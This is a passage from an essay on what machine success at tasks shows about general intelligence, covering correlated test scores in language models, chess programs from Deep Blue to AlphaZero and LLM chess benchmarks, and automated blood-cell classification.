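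Some machines do have correlated abilities. Krakauer collected test scores for 39 language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text. Eight of the tests had enough data to compare with one another, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. On a set of five tests, a single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a weaker but still dominant factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. For these systems, a high score on one test is better evidence about the other tests than it would be for a person.

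But the causes may be quite different from those in people. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so old models tend to be bad at everything and new ones good at everything. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies tune them to do well on well-known tests. Kearns (2026) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor was largely a stand-in for model size. When he separated size from ability, the dominant factor disappeared, and he could better predict models' results on tests he had held back.

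A correlation that comes from size is still useful, since a large model that does well on one test will probably do well on the next. But the inference depends on the system resembling those in the sample. It would fail for a small model trained only to do mathematics, and it doesn't apply to a chess engine. The correlation may also be weakening among language models. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specially for reasoning. The later group contained just four models, so the fall could be due to chance.

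A model can also do well on a test because the questions and answers were in its training data. Memorising the answers is a narrow way to pass almost any fixed test, however much ability people would need. Kearns notes that changing just the names in an arithmetic problem can shift models' scores substantially. If a model solves a problem with the original names but not with new ones, its first answer was poor evidence that it could do arithmetic.

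### When it is fair to think less of chess

In *Our Concept of Ourselves* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that people would think less of chess, and warned that if we met every achievement by lowering its intellectual value, we might have a lot of revising to do over the next half century. Some of this revising follows from Bayes' rule. In 1979 it was reasonable, if perhaps too confident, to give a narrow program a 0.1 chance of ever beating the world champion. Then Deep Blue did it by examining some 200 million move sequences a second, with no ability to do anything else. Raising that 0.1 to 0.9 moves us from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one, where another program's win at chess is much weaker evidence of wide ability. Similarly, wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain once we notice that the sprinkler is on.

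Hofstadter changed his mind in much this way in 1996, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in one game but lost the match. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't", he said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He added that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and had helped design a program that imitated a grandmaster's thinking. He later admitted that he had not foreseen the importance of brute force. Unlike Hofstadter, he was happy to call what Deep Blue did thinking.

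The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison with flight to defend Deep Blue. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to deserve much credit for intelligence, but he rejected the argument that it had none because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not intelligent themselves, and that this must be true of the brain as well. Grandmasters may unconsciously compare a position with thousands they have studied, and a computer that did this openly would look as blind as Deep Blue.

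McDermott's distinction suggests a test for whether someone who lowers their estimate of what a task shows about general intelligence is being fair or moving the goalposts. A fair revision rests on a discovery that a system can do the task without the wider abilities we thought it needed. It isn't enough that a machine has done the task, or that we understand how. The new estimate must also apply to failures. If chess needs no general intelligence, the poor play of earlier programs was never strong evidence that machines lacked it, and critics who used that argument should withdraw it. Ideally, critics would also say in advance which tasks they would accept as evidence, and stand by each one until somebody finds a narrow solution to it.

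Hofstadter does fairly well on this test. He could point to the method that had changed his mind, and he said it would trouble him if a computer produced music or literature at an artistic level. The philosopher John Searle did not need to revise his view. He compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. On that view, winning at chess would never have counted for much, so Searle wasn't changing his standard after the machine won. But he also couldn't treat a machine's failure at chess as important evidence.

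After the 1996 match, Davis wrote that Kasparov's victory proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about the value of stepping outside a problem, since Kasparov had won by working out where Deep Blue was weak. He added that the essential point would remain even if a later program won. But if a win for Kasparov supports the claim, a win for the computer must count against it to some extent. Davis could fairly say that it would count only a little, because brute force might overcome the advantage of abstraction in chess and not elsewhere, but then Kasparov's victory is also only weak evidence for the claim.

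In the 1990 passage, Kurzweil named some harder tasks, such as reading a book and writing a synopsis or critique of it, which he expected computers to do in the first half of the twenty-first century. He thought this would require a computer to update its own store of knowledge with what it read. Language models now summarise books, yet GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. So a good summary is weaker evidence of lasting learning than Kurzweil supposed. But a critic who dismissed it as evidence altogether would have to explain how a system could summarise unfamiliar books on many subjects without a wide range of other abilities.

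### When failures count

The same numbers apply to the failures that sceptics point to. On the test that narrow systems rarely pass, a system with wide ability fails 5 per cent of the time and a narrow one 90 per cent, so a failure lowers the probability of wide ability from 0.2 to about 0.01. On the test that narrow systems usually pass, a failure lowers it to 0.11, so an easy test can help rule systems out even though passing it is only weak evidence of wide ability.

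These results depend on the assumption that a system with wide ability would almost always pass. But such a system might be very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. If it had only an even chance of passing the harder test, a failure would lower the probability that the system has wide ability from 0.2 to 0.12, which would leave the question open. As Chollet observed, people aren't very good at finding the longest route through a set of points, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

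Some of the things McDermott lists that Deep Blue couldn't do are stronger evidence against wider ability than others. It couldn't pick up a chess piece, but neither can some people with severe paralysis, who may be excellent players. Its inability to discuss the game it had just won is stronger evidence. Davis adds that it couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. A beginner who knows the rules can work that out, but Deep Blue had no way to produce an answer, even if someone had given it a way to receive the question.

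A failure by today's machines is much weaker evidence about what later machines will do. Simon's ten years ran out in 1967 without a computer champion, which was a good reason to doubt his forecasts but hardly a reason to think that no machine would ever win. McDermott, by contrast, was too pessimistic. He told his students after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players, but Deep Blue won the rematch the following year.

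## Chess: what search, self-play and language models each showed

Forecasts about chess mattered so much because researchers had long treated the game as a test case for thought. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who described how to program a computer for chess in 1950, thought the game suited this purpose well because its rules and goal are exact and it is neither trivially easy nor impossibly hard. He also predicted that, since people generally believed good chess required thinking, a successful program would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their definition of thinking. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

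John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to learn about heredity in general. In 1997 he complained that computer chess had developed much as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. On his view, chess was useful to AI only if the winning methods taught researchers something about other kinds of thinking.

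### Searching a game tree

Until the late 2010s, nearly all strong chess programs followed a plan Shannon had set out. A program can rarely look ahead to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and uses an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is ahead, to score the positions it has reached. A simple one counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then subtracts Black's total from White's. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming White will always choose the highest available and Black the lowest, a procedure called minimax.

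Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each.

| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| B | −1 | +9 | +6 | −1 |
| C | +4 | +1 | +7 | +1 |

Move B has the highest average score and would gain White a lot against a careless opponent. But a good opponent would choose the first reply, leaving White a pawn down. Minimax chooses A, which guarantees White at least +2.

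Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. The program examines move A first and finds that White can get +2. It turns to B, finds that the first reply leads to −1, and skips the other two replies, because B is already worse than A whatever they lead to. The first reply to C gives +4, which means C could still be better than A, but the second gives +1, so the program skips the third. It scores six positions instead of nine.

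The savings grow rapidly with search depth. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, four for each side, leads to about 2.25 trillion final positions. If the program always tried the best move first, alpha-beta would reduce that to about 3 million. No program can order its moves this well, because one that could would not need to search. But good guesses about which moves are best achieve much of the saving.

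### Deep Blue

IBM's machine did this in parallel on 30 processors and 480 chips designed solely for chess, according to *Deep Blue*, a 2002 paper by three of the machine's builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu. Software on the processors searched the first levels of the tree, then passed positions to the chips, which searched the last few levels and scored the resulting positions. Each chip could examine at least 2 million positions a second. The whole machine averaged 126 million a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match, less than the 200 million that reporters usually quoted. It looked about 12 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and followed forcing sequences much further.

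Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 features, such as king safety and rook placement. The engineers set most of their values by hand. Grandmasters helped them prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the machine could also draw on statistics from 700,000 games between strong players. For endgames with five or fewer pieces, it could look up the correct result in a table. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½, losing the first game, winning the second and sixth, and drawing the other three.

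Alpha-beta is the easiest part of Deep Blue's design to reuse, and it was already about forty years old. It works for any game where two players take turns, both see the whole position and one player's gain is the other's loss, though someone still has to supply the rules and a good evaluation function. It does not directly suit poker, because players hide their cards. It also failed to produce a strong Go program, because a Go position offers around 250 moves and nobody could write a reliable formula for who was ahead. Deep Blue's methods for dividing a search among many processors could help with other large searches. The chips, the 8,000 features, the opening book and the endgame tables were useful only for chess, and they account for much of Deep Blue's advantage over earlier programs that used the same kind of search.

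### Searle's Chess Room

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He granted for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but denied that this would tell us anything about understanding or consciousness. His objection hardly depended on which parts engineers could reuse.

Searle's argument starts with the symbols inside the machine. Programmers used some to represent pieces and others to represent moves, but nothing in the computer connected them with chess. The same symbols could have stood for baseball plays or dance steps. Searle then imagines a man who doesn't know how to play chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that mean nothing to him, and he looks up which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the symbols describe chess positions and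 moves, and the book is so good that he wins his games. People outside think he understands chess, but he doesn't. Searle concludes that if following the program gives the man no understanding, running it can't by itself give a computer any. This "Chess Room" is a version of his better-known Chinese Room, in which the man answers questions in Chinese the same way.

Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books the following month. He said Searle had misread him, because he had discussed Deep Blue to show how different its approach was from a human player's. In his account, people think by recognising subtle patterns, and machines built on the same principles could do so too. He also wrote, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do", and argued that the man in the room is likewise only one small part of a system, its central processor. He said any understanding would belong to the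 whole system, including the rule book and the man's notes.

Searle answered that if the man has no way to get from symbols to their meanings, neither does the whole system. He also quoted a passage from Kurzweil's book which suggested that Deep Blue had been "thinking through the implications of each move and countermove" while Kasparov had too little time to think. So Kurzweil was willing to describe the machine as thinking, though this is compatible with his claim that it thought in a very different way from a person.

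Kurzweil's argument is a good reply to the Chinese Room, because a system that could discuss anything in Chinese would need a great deal of connected knowledge. It helps Deep Blue less, because nothing in the whole machine, including its chips and tables, linked a bishop to anything outside the game. But Searle's argument would apply equally to Deep Blue and to a computer that could do every job a person can, as long as that computer worked by running a program. General intelligence here means the ability to reach goals, so Searle could accept that such a computer was generally intelligent while denying that it understood anything. His argument therefore doesn't refute conclusion C, that general machine intelligence is possible.

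In the exchange, Kurzweil wrote that human thinking "follows a very different paradigm" from Deep Blue's, which implies that he did not see a faster Deep Blue as a route to general intelligence. He and his critics therefore disagreed less than the tone of their letters suggests about whether Deep Blue's methods led towards general intelligence (conclusion B).

### AlphaZero and MuZero

Two decades later, DeepMind built AlphaZero with almost none of the chess knowledge that engineers had written into Deep Blue. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues described in full in 2018, started with the rules and a neural network with random settings. For each position, the network estimates who will win and gives every legal move a probability, which serves as a guess at how good the move is.

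AlphaZero uses these guesses to guide a search. It follows one line of play after another, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, and uses the network to evaluate each new position. The search usually corrects some of the network's mistakes. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60 per cent and another 10 per cent, but the search follows 800 lines of play and chooses the second move in 500 of them because it leads to better positions. Training then moves the network's probability for the second move closer to 500 in 800, or 62.5 per cent. It also moves the network's prediction of the winner closer to the game's actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, which provides better examples for further training. All of the games come from the program playing against itself.

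AlphaZero became stronger than Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine, after nine hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, but its neural network's evaluations made up for the smaller search. AlphaZero's approach was closer than Deep Blue's to what Kurzweil meant by recognising patterns, although it still examined far more positions than any person could.

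The same procedure also produced champions at shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not have played Go. Each network started from random settings, so nothing AlphaZero had learned about chess made shogi quicker to learn. AlphaZero is a fairly general method for training narrow systems, each able to play one game.

The method also depends on conditions that few real tasks meet. It needs an exact simulator, a clear result at the end, and practice fast enough to repeat millions of times. AlphaZero played about 44 million chess games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. The method therefore rates much lower on Chollet's measure than its results might suggest.

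MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, relaxed one of those conditions. AlphaZero looked ahead using the true rules of the game, whereas MuZero learned its own model from practice. It searched by using this model to predict the reward, the best next move and the eventual result of a sequence of actions. It equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games without being given their rules. MuZero still needed an environment to practise in, and DeepMind again trained it separately for each game. But planning with a learned model is useful in many more situations than planning with rules supplied by an engineer, so MuZero is better evidence for conclusion B than Deep Blue is.

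Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, recount how Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation function with a neural network. They also describe a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project inspired by AlphaZero, that plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching. Narrow chess programs can therefore rely on massive search, a trained network with a modest search, or a trained network alone. This means Deep Blue's brute force is not the only reason chess is a poor test of wider ability, since a program can also acquire something like a grandmaster's intuition without any ability outside the game.

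### How well general-purpose models play

A large language model can draft a contract, write software and discuss poetry, and Hofstadter expected a champion chess program to have similarly wide abilities. Yet language models played chess poorly for years, and they still lose to programs that can only play chess. If chess skill came with wide ability, we might expect these models to play very well.

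In August 2025 Google and its data-science site Kaggle held an exhibition tournament for eight language models to open a project called Game Arena. The models received the position as text. According to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, they had no tools and nothing checked their moves before they played them. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reported that OpenAI's o3 won all three rounds 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, estimated o3's rating at about 1200 and Grok 4's at about 800, according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said the company had spent "almost no effort on chess".

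A few games in a knockout are a poor basis for a rating. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explained that the official ranking came from a much larger set of games, in which every model played every other. In those games, o3 earned an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 earned 1395. On the Elo scale that chess players use, a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. By comparison, Chessdom notes that a program needs an estimated 3000 to enter the leading tournament for chess engines.

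Newer models play considerably better. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking in February, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. By October, Bhaskar and colleagues had tested several models in 32 games each against engines of varying strength. They reported the results on the rating scale of Lichess, a chess website whose ratings run higher than official ones.

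| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen, a language model built for chess | 2697 |
| Median FIDE master, two titles below grandmaster | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1822 |

At these ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be a strong club player but score only about 5 per cent against the median grandmaster. Thirty-two games leave a wide margin of error, and both companies now have newer models.

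The conditions of a test can matter more than the difference between models. *ChessBench* (2026), a second-hand summary of another benchmark that was written by a language model, puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, more than 1,000 points lower. The scales differ, and that benchmark appears to penalise illegal moves heavily, but such a large gap is reason not to treat any one figure as the model's true strength. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models beat an engine that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to a program that chose its moves at random. Poor chess was not the only reason models did badly. In one set of games reported in an earlier version, *ChessArena* (2025), the testing software could not read the format of 51.1 per cent of o3's replies, while only 1.6 per cent were illegal moves. Another model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, made legal moves 74.4 per cent of the time by itself and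 97.6 per cent when the researchers gave it a list to choose from.

Puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because a model does not have to get through a whole game. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4 solved 19.5 per cent of 1,000 puzzles and GPT-4o solved 50.1 per cent, although GPT-4o proposed an illegal move in 12.7 per cent. Bhaskar and colleagues used a different set of 1,000 puzzles and asked for a whole sequence of moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move was sound in 82.5 per cent of these puzzles, and its whole sequence was free of mistakes in 66.9 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well.

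Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 new puzzles, each with a single best move, because models might have seen older ones during training. When it was published in December 2025, every leading model had solved fewer than 40 per cent of them. Five human players, rated from about 1700 to 2400, each tried a sample of 20. The best two solved 75 per cent and the weakest 40 per cent. The sample was slightly harder than the full set, so the best models of that time were probably a little below the weakest of these experienced players.

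### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Illegal moves reveal more about a language model than its chess rating does. According to a chess column in The Spectator, almost all of a group of games between language models began with the Sicilian Defence, an opening that people have written a great deal about. Perhaps the models play sensibly where they have many examples to draw on and badly elsewhere.

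*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested this with 1,500 positions. A third were well-known positions that had each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. Another third came from playing 20 random legal moves from the start, ten for each side. For the rest, the researchers placed pieces on the board at random, with a few rules to keep the position valid. They asked each model for the strongest move and ran most of the tests at the lowest reasoning setting, in which a model does little or no reasoning before it answers.

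| Illegal moves | Well-known positions | After 20 random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rules are the same in all three columns. A bishop moves diagonally in any position, so a player who has fully grasped the rules should not break them more often because a position looks strange. Pleiss and colleagues regard these figures as their most robust evidence that models generalise poorly. Move quality also fell, but that is harder to interpret, since random positions may be more difficult.

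Some of the moves counted as illegal were notation errors, which made up 14.4 per cent of Claude's answers across all the positions. The low reasoning setting matters much more. GPT-5, released in August 2025, made far fewer illegal moves when Pleiss and colleagues let it reason at a moderate level. Its average loss per move in the random positions fell from about 8.5 pawns to 3, on a measure that counts an illegal move as a loss of 10 pawns. In the well-known positions, the loss fell from about half a pawn to about a tenth.

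Pleiss and colleagues note that reasoning reduced the loss by a smaller proportion in the random positions (65 per cent) than in the familiar ones (77 per cent). They suggest that reasoning mostly helps models to exploit what they have already memorised. This seems too strong. A model could not have memorised good moves for pieces scattered at random, so one that improves this much by working through the position must be applying the rules to some extent. But GPT-5 still lost 3 pawns a move, which is very poor play, and it wrote about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per position. The results suggest that the 2025 model could apply the rules in strange positions, but slowly and unreliably. A person who had learned the rules last week would also seldom choose a good move in such a position, but would probably choose a legal one.

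### What a gap, or its closing, would show

A model that plays worse than Deep Blue did in 1997 could still be generally intelligent, since nearly everyone plays worse than Deep Blue and most people could not beat a grandmaster after years of practice. Following the rules is a better test, because most adults can learn to do it in an afternoon. The illegal moves therefore count more heavily against the models than the lost games do, though mainly against models that answer without reasoning.

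If general-purpose models caught up with grandmasters, what we could infer would depend on how they did it. A company could train a model on millions of chess games, which Chollet would call buying the skill. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama language model trained on chess reached an estimated rating of 2630. Queen, a chess model built by Bhaskar and colleagues, shows even more clearly that a high rating need not reflect general ability. They connected a small language model with hardly any chess training to a Leela network, so it could use the network's internal description of each position. Queen outplayed Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost 500 points with about a thousandth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. An early version rated 1782, but only 514 without the Leela network, so most of its strength depended on that narrow component.

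Ranking these systems by chess strength would thus nearly reverse their order by generality, putting Leela first, Queen next and the general-purpose models last. Even within chess, success at one task can be a poor guide to success at another. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a tiny model that can only solve chess puzzles, yet does better on beginners' puzzles than several larger language models trained to understand the game. Despite its strength at chess, Queen scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol (2.76 against 3.61 out of 5) when a language model judged how well each used chess concepts to explain its moves.

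A rise in chess strength would be better evidence of wide ability if it were a by-product of training a model to reason about other things. Musk's remark suggests that Grok 4's chess strength arose this way. GPT-5 benefited greatly from reasoning in random positions, which suggests the same, because working through consequences step by step is useful for much besides chess. But companies rarely disclose how much chess their training data contains, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement since 2025 is a by-product. New puzzles and strange positions help to answer that question much more than a rating against ordinary opponents does, and a game with newly invented rules would too.

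Game Arena did not let models use chess engines. A model with access to a computer could run Stockfish and beat any person alive, as a beginner with a phone can, but those wins would not be evidence that it could calculate well. Its ability to find and use the right program would still be useful for many other tasks.

### What chess supports

Deep Blue, AlphaZero and MuZero give no support to Conclusion A, that the system itself is generally intelligent. We know how all three work, and none of them could use its chess ability for anything else. The case for generality is much stronger for language models, but it rests on the range of other things they do. Reasoning successfully about new chess positions strengthens that case a little, although they also weaken it slightly when they break rules they can state correctly.

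Whether chess supports conclusion B depends on the method. Deep Blue's hand-tuned knowledge led to stronger chess machines but little else. AlphaZero's cycle, in which a program searches for something better than its first guess and then learns from what it finds, has proved more adaptable. Bhaskar and colleagues used a version of it to train Queen, with written explanations in place of numerical scores. Queen examined the positions after its most promising moves, another language model merged the results into an improved explanation, and Queen learned from that. Its rating rose by 915 points over seven rounds. This is evidence that the method can work on language as well as on moves, but the subject was still chess, and Stockfish was available throughout to identify mistakes. Without a reliable way to identify mistakes, the cycle has much less to learn from. Chess therefore supports B in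 the sense that some of its methods are useful ingredients, but it gives little reason to think that they would be sufficient.

Chess supports C only slightly. Deep Blue's win in 1997 refuted the argument that machines could never play like champions because chess needs real thought, and so could never match people in general. AlphaZero refuted the claim that a machine can only return the expertise its programmers put in. These results removed two bad arguments against C without providing a good argument for it. Even if general machine intelligence were impossible for some reason we haven't discovered, we would still expect machines to succeed at chess, because it has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited, easily generated practice games.

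## Blood-cell images: what recognising a cell requires

A machine that recognises blood cells well has an ability that Deep Blue never needed, because the task lacks the features that made chess so suitable for machines. Nobody has written exact rules for what makes a cell a monocyte, laboratories have to collect the images from real patients, and most answers can be checked only against the opinions of experts, who often disagree.

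### Finding a cell, naming it and diagnosing a patient

To prepare a blood smear, a technician spreads a thin film of blood on a glass slide and stains it so that the parts of each cell take on different colours. The technician then does a differential count, sorting the white cells by type under a microscope and counting each type. Neutrophils and lymphocytes make up more than three quarters of the white cells, and most of the rest are monocytes, eosinophils and basophils. The technician also flags abnormal cells. The most worrying are blasts, immature cells that normally stay in the bone marrow and whose presence in the blood can be a sign of leukaemia. In the reference method, two experienced examiners count 200 cells on a slide, according to *Performance evaluation of the digital morphology analyser Sysmex DI-60*.

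The phrase "diagnosing blood-cell images" covers three separate tasks. A system first has to locate the white cells among far more numerous red ones, then name each cell's type. Diagnosing the patient is a further step, because identifying a neutrophil, for example, doesn't establish whether the patient is healthy or has pneumonia. Doctors combine the counts of each cell type with symptoms and other tests, which for leukaemia usually include a bone-marrow sample and genetic analysis.

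Even the name given to a cell can't always be checked against a fully reliable standard, so when a machine and a person disagree, the machine isn't always wrong. Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025), in *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, point out that experts defined some cell types by eye, and no independent test can confirm them. Panozzo, Ramnarain and colleagues (2025), in *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory*, describe a comparison of 73 technologists with an expert reference. The squared correlation between their counts and the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for neutrophils but only 0.41 for monocytes and 0.32 for basophils. Chance explains some of this disagreement. If 1 per cent of a patient's white cells are basophils, a count of 200 cells will include none about 13 per cent of the time.

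### Measured features and decision rules

Engineers built the first automated image systems, such as CELLSCAN and the Cydac scanning microscope, in the 1960s. They were slow, only partly automatic and not very accurate, so few laboratories adopted them. In 1966 Judith Prewitt and Mortimer Mendelsohn, at the University of Pennsylvania, described a method typical of these programs. The computer counted how many points in the image had each level of darkness. The nucleus, the rest of the cell and the background formed separate peaks in this count, so the program could separate them by using the low points between the peaks as cutoffs. It then measured the parts and applied a decision rule to the measurements.

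Two measurements are enough to show the principle. Suppose a program records how much of the cell's area the nucleus fills, and how round the nucleus is, with 1 for a perfect circle. A lymphocyte typically has a round nucleus that nearly fills the cell, a monocyte often has a kidney-shaped one, and a neutrophil has one divided into lobes. The program compares each new cell with the average for every type and chooses the nearest, where

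distance = √((difference in nucleus share)² + (difference in roundness)²)

The new cell in this invented example has a nucleus share of 0.62 and a roundness of 0.75.

| Type | Average nucleus share | Average roundness | Distance from the new cell | Distance if the stain is paler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphocyte | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Monocyte | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Neutrophil | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

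The program correctly classifies the cell as a monocyte. If another laboratory used a paler stain, the outer quarter of the cell could fade into the background. The nucleus would then seem to fill 0.62 ÷ 0.75, or 0.83, of what remains visible, and the program would classify the same cell as a lymphocyte.

Like a lymphocyte, a blast can have a round nucleus that nearly fills the cell. A blast that measured 0.86 and 0.89 would be only 0.01 from the lymphocyte average, so the program would mistake it for a lymphocyte in what looks like an easy case. The texture of the nucleus might distinguish the two, but an engineer would have to think of measuring it.

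Other engineers found a way to count common white cells without looking at them. Wallace Coulter patented a machine in 1953 in which cells pass one at a time through a small opening between two electrodes, each producing an electrical pulse. *Developments of Conventional and Microfluidic Flow Cytometry* reports that by 1977 such a machine could sort white cells into three groups by size. Later models also measured scattered light and distinguished all five common types. Laboratories still use machines like these for routine counts, and examine a smear mainly when the machine flags something unusual. An accurate count of common cells is therefore poor evidence of the ability to see, let alone of general intelligence.

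### Machines that propose and people who confirm

Digital image systems reached hospitals at about the time Kurzweil was citing them. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Microscopy Applications in Diagnostic Hematopathology*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the DiffMaster Octavia in 2001, and the widely used CellaVision DM96 followed in 2004. A CellaVision system finds the white cells at low magnification, photographs each one at high magnification, and uses a neural network to propose a type. The technician then reviews the pictures, grouped by proposed type, and corrects the mistakes.

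In the largest cell-by-cell comparison that Panozzo and colleagues list, covering 51,699 cells, the DM96 proposed the right type for 96 per cent of neutrophils and lymphocytes, 89 per cent of monocytes, 66 per cent of eosinophils and 62 per cent of basophils. The comparison counted a proposal as right if it matched the type a person settled on after seeing it, so the machine could never outscore the person. Still, the figures suggest that step 2 of Kurzweil's argument, that machines now do these tasks as well as people, was roughly true for the most common cells and false for others.

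The DM96 was better at flagging possible leukaemia than at measuring it. Cornet, Perol and Troussard (2008), in *Performance evaluation and relevance of the CellaVision™ DM96 system in routine analysis*, examined samples from 440 patients whose routine counts had shown abnormalities. The system detected blasts in every patient who had them. But according to Panozzo and colleagues, its blast count agreed only moderately with a manual count until a person had reviewed the images, and it often mistook lymphoid blasts for ordinary lymphocytes, as the program with two measurements would. Because the software could only choose from a fixed list of categories, it also couldn't identify some rarer cells, including hairy cells, which are typical of one kind of leukaemia.

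The main benefit was often the time saved. In one test, five scientists took an average of 80 minutes to complete 30 differential counts with the system, and 174 minutes with a microscope. But in another, technologists with little experience of the system were slower with it. In a Danish analysis of 4,354 samples, a person's corrections changed the neutrophil counts so little that the researchers judged the uncorrected counts good enough for diagnosis.

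### Learning the features from examples

With convolutional neural networks, engineers no longer had to choose the measurements. These networks have a layered design partly inspired by studies of vision in the brain. Each network slides small filters across an image. The first filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these responses into larger shapes and textures. During training, the computer compares the network's answer with an expert's label and adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of images, the filters end up picking out whatever helps to separate the labelled types.

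In 2019, Christian Matek and colleagues in Munich used this method on 18,365 images from 100 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and 100 people without it. They reported that it recognised blasts at a human level, and two years later they released images of more than 170,000 bone-marrow cells. *CytoDINO* (2025) notes that such networks often struggled with rare cell types. They need many labelled examples, and laboratories have the fewest examples of the rarest cells.

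A network may also learn the wrong thing. In *Deep learning for diagnosis of acute promyelocytic leukemia*, Sidhom and colleagues (2021) trained networks to distinguish that disease from other acute myeloid leukaemias. In their first group of patients, every slide from before 2018 came from someone with the disease, and the stain changes colour slightly as it ages, so a network could have scored well by recognising old slides. The researchers noticed this and corrected for it before training. Otherwise, a high score would have been nearly worthless as evidence that the network could recognise the disease, and no one could have detected the problem from the score alone.

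### Pre-training on many kinds of images

Newer systems learn most of what they use before they are given any cell labels. In *DinoBloom*, Koch, Wagner and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 380,000 white-cell images from 13 public collections and used them to continue training DINOv2, a family of models that had already learned from 142 million ordinary images. This stage needs no labels. One copy of the network receives an image with patches hidden, another receives the full image, and training pushes the first towards the same description as the second. The resulting model turns any cell image into a list of numbers. A simple classifier can then learn from labelled examples which lists belong to which cell type.

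Koch and colleagues kept one collection, from a hospital in Barcelona, out of this training. When they trained a simple classifier on labelled cells from that collection, the largest DinoBloom model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each cell type) of 86.6 per cent. The original DINOv2 of the same size, with no special training on cells, reached 84.5 per cent. So a model trained mostly on everyday pictures had already learned most of what it needed to separate these cells, a kind of transfer that AlphaZero did not show between games. The extra training helped much more on 21 types of bone-marrow cell, where the best DinoBloom model reached 71.4 per cent and the best rival 54.4 per cent, although DinoBloom's training had included other images from the same bone-marrow collection.

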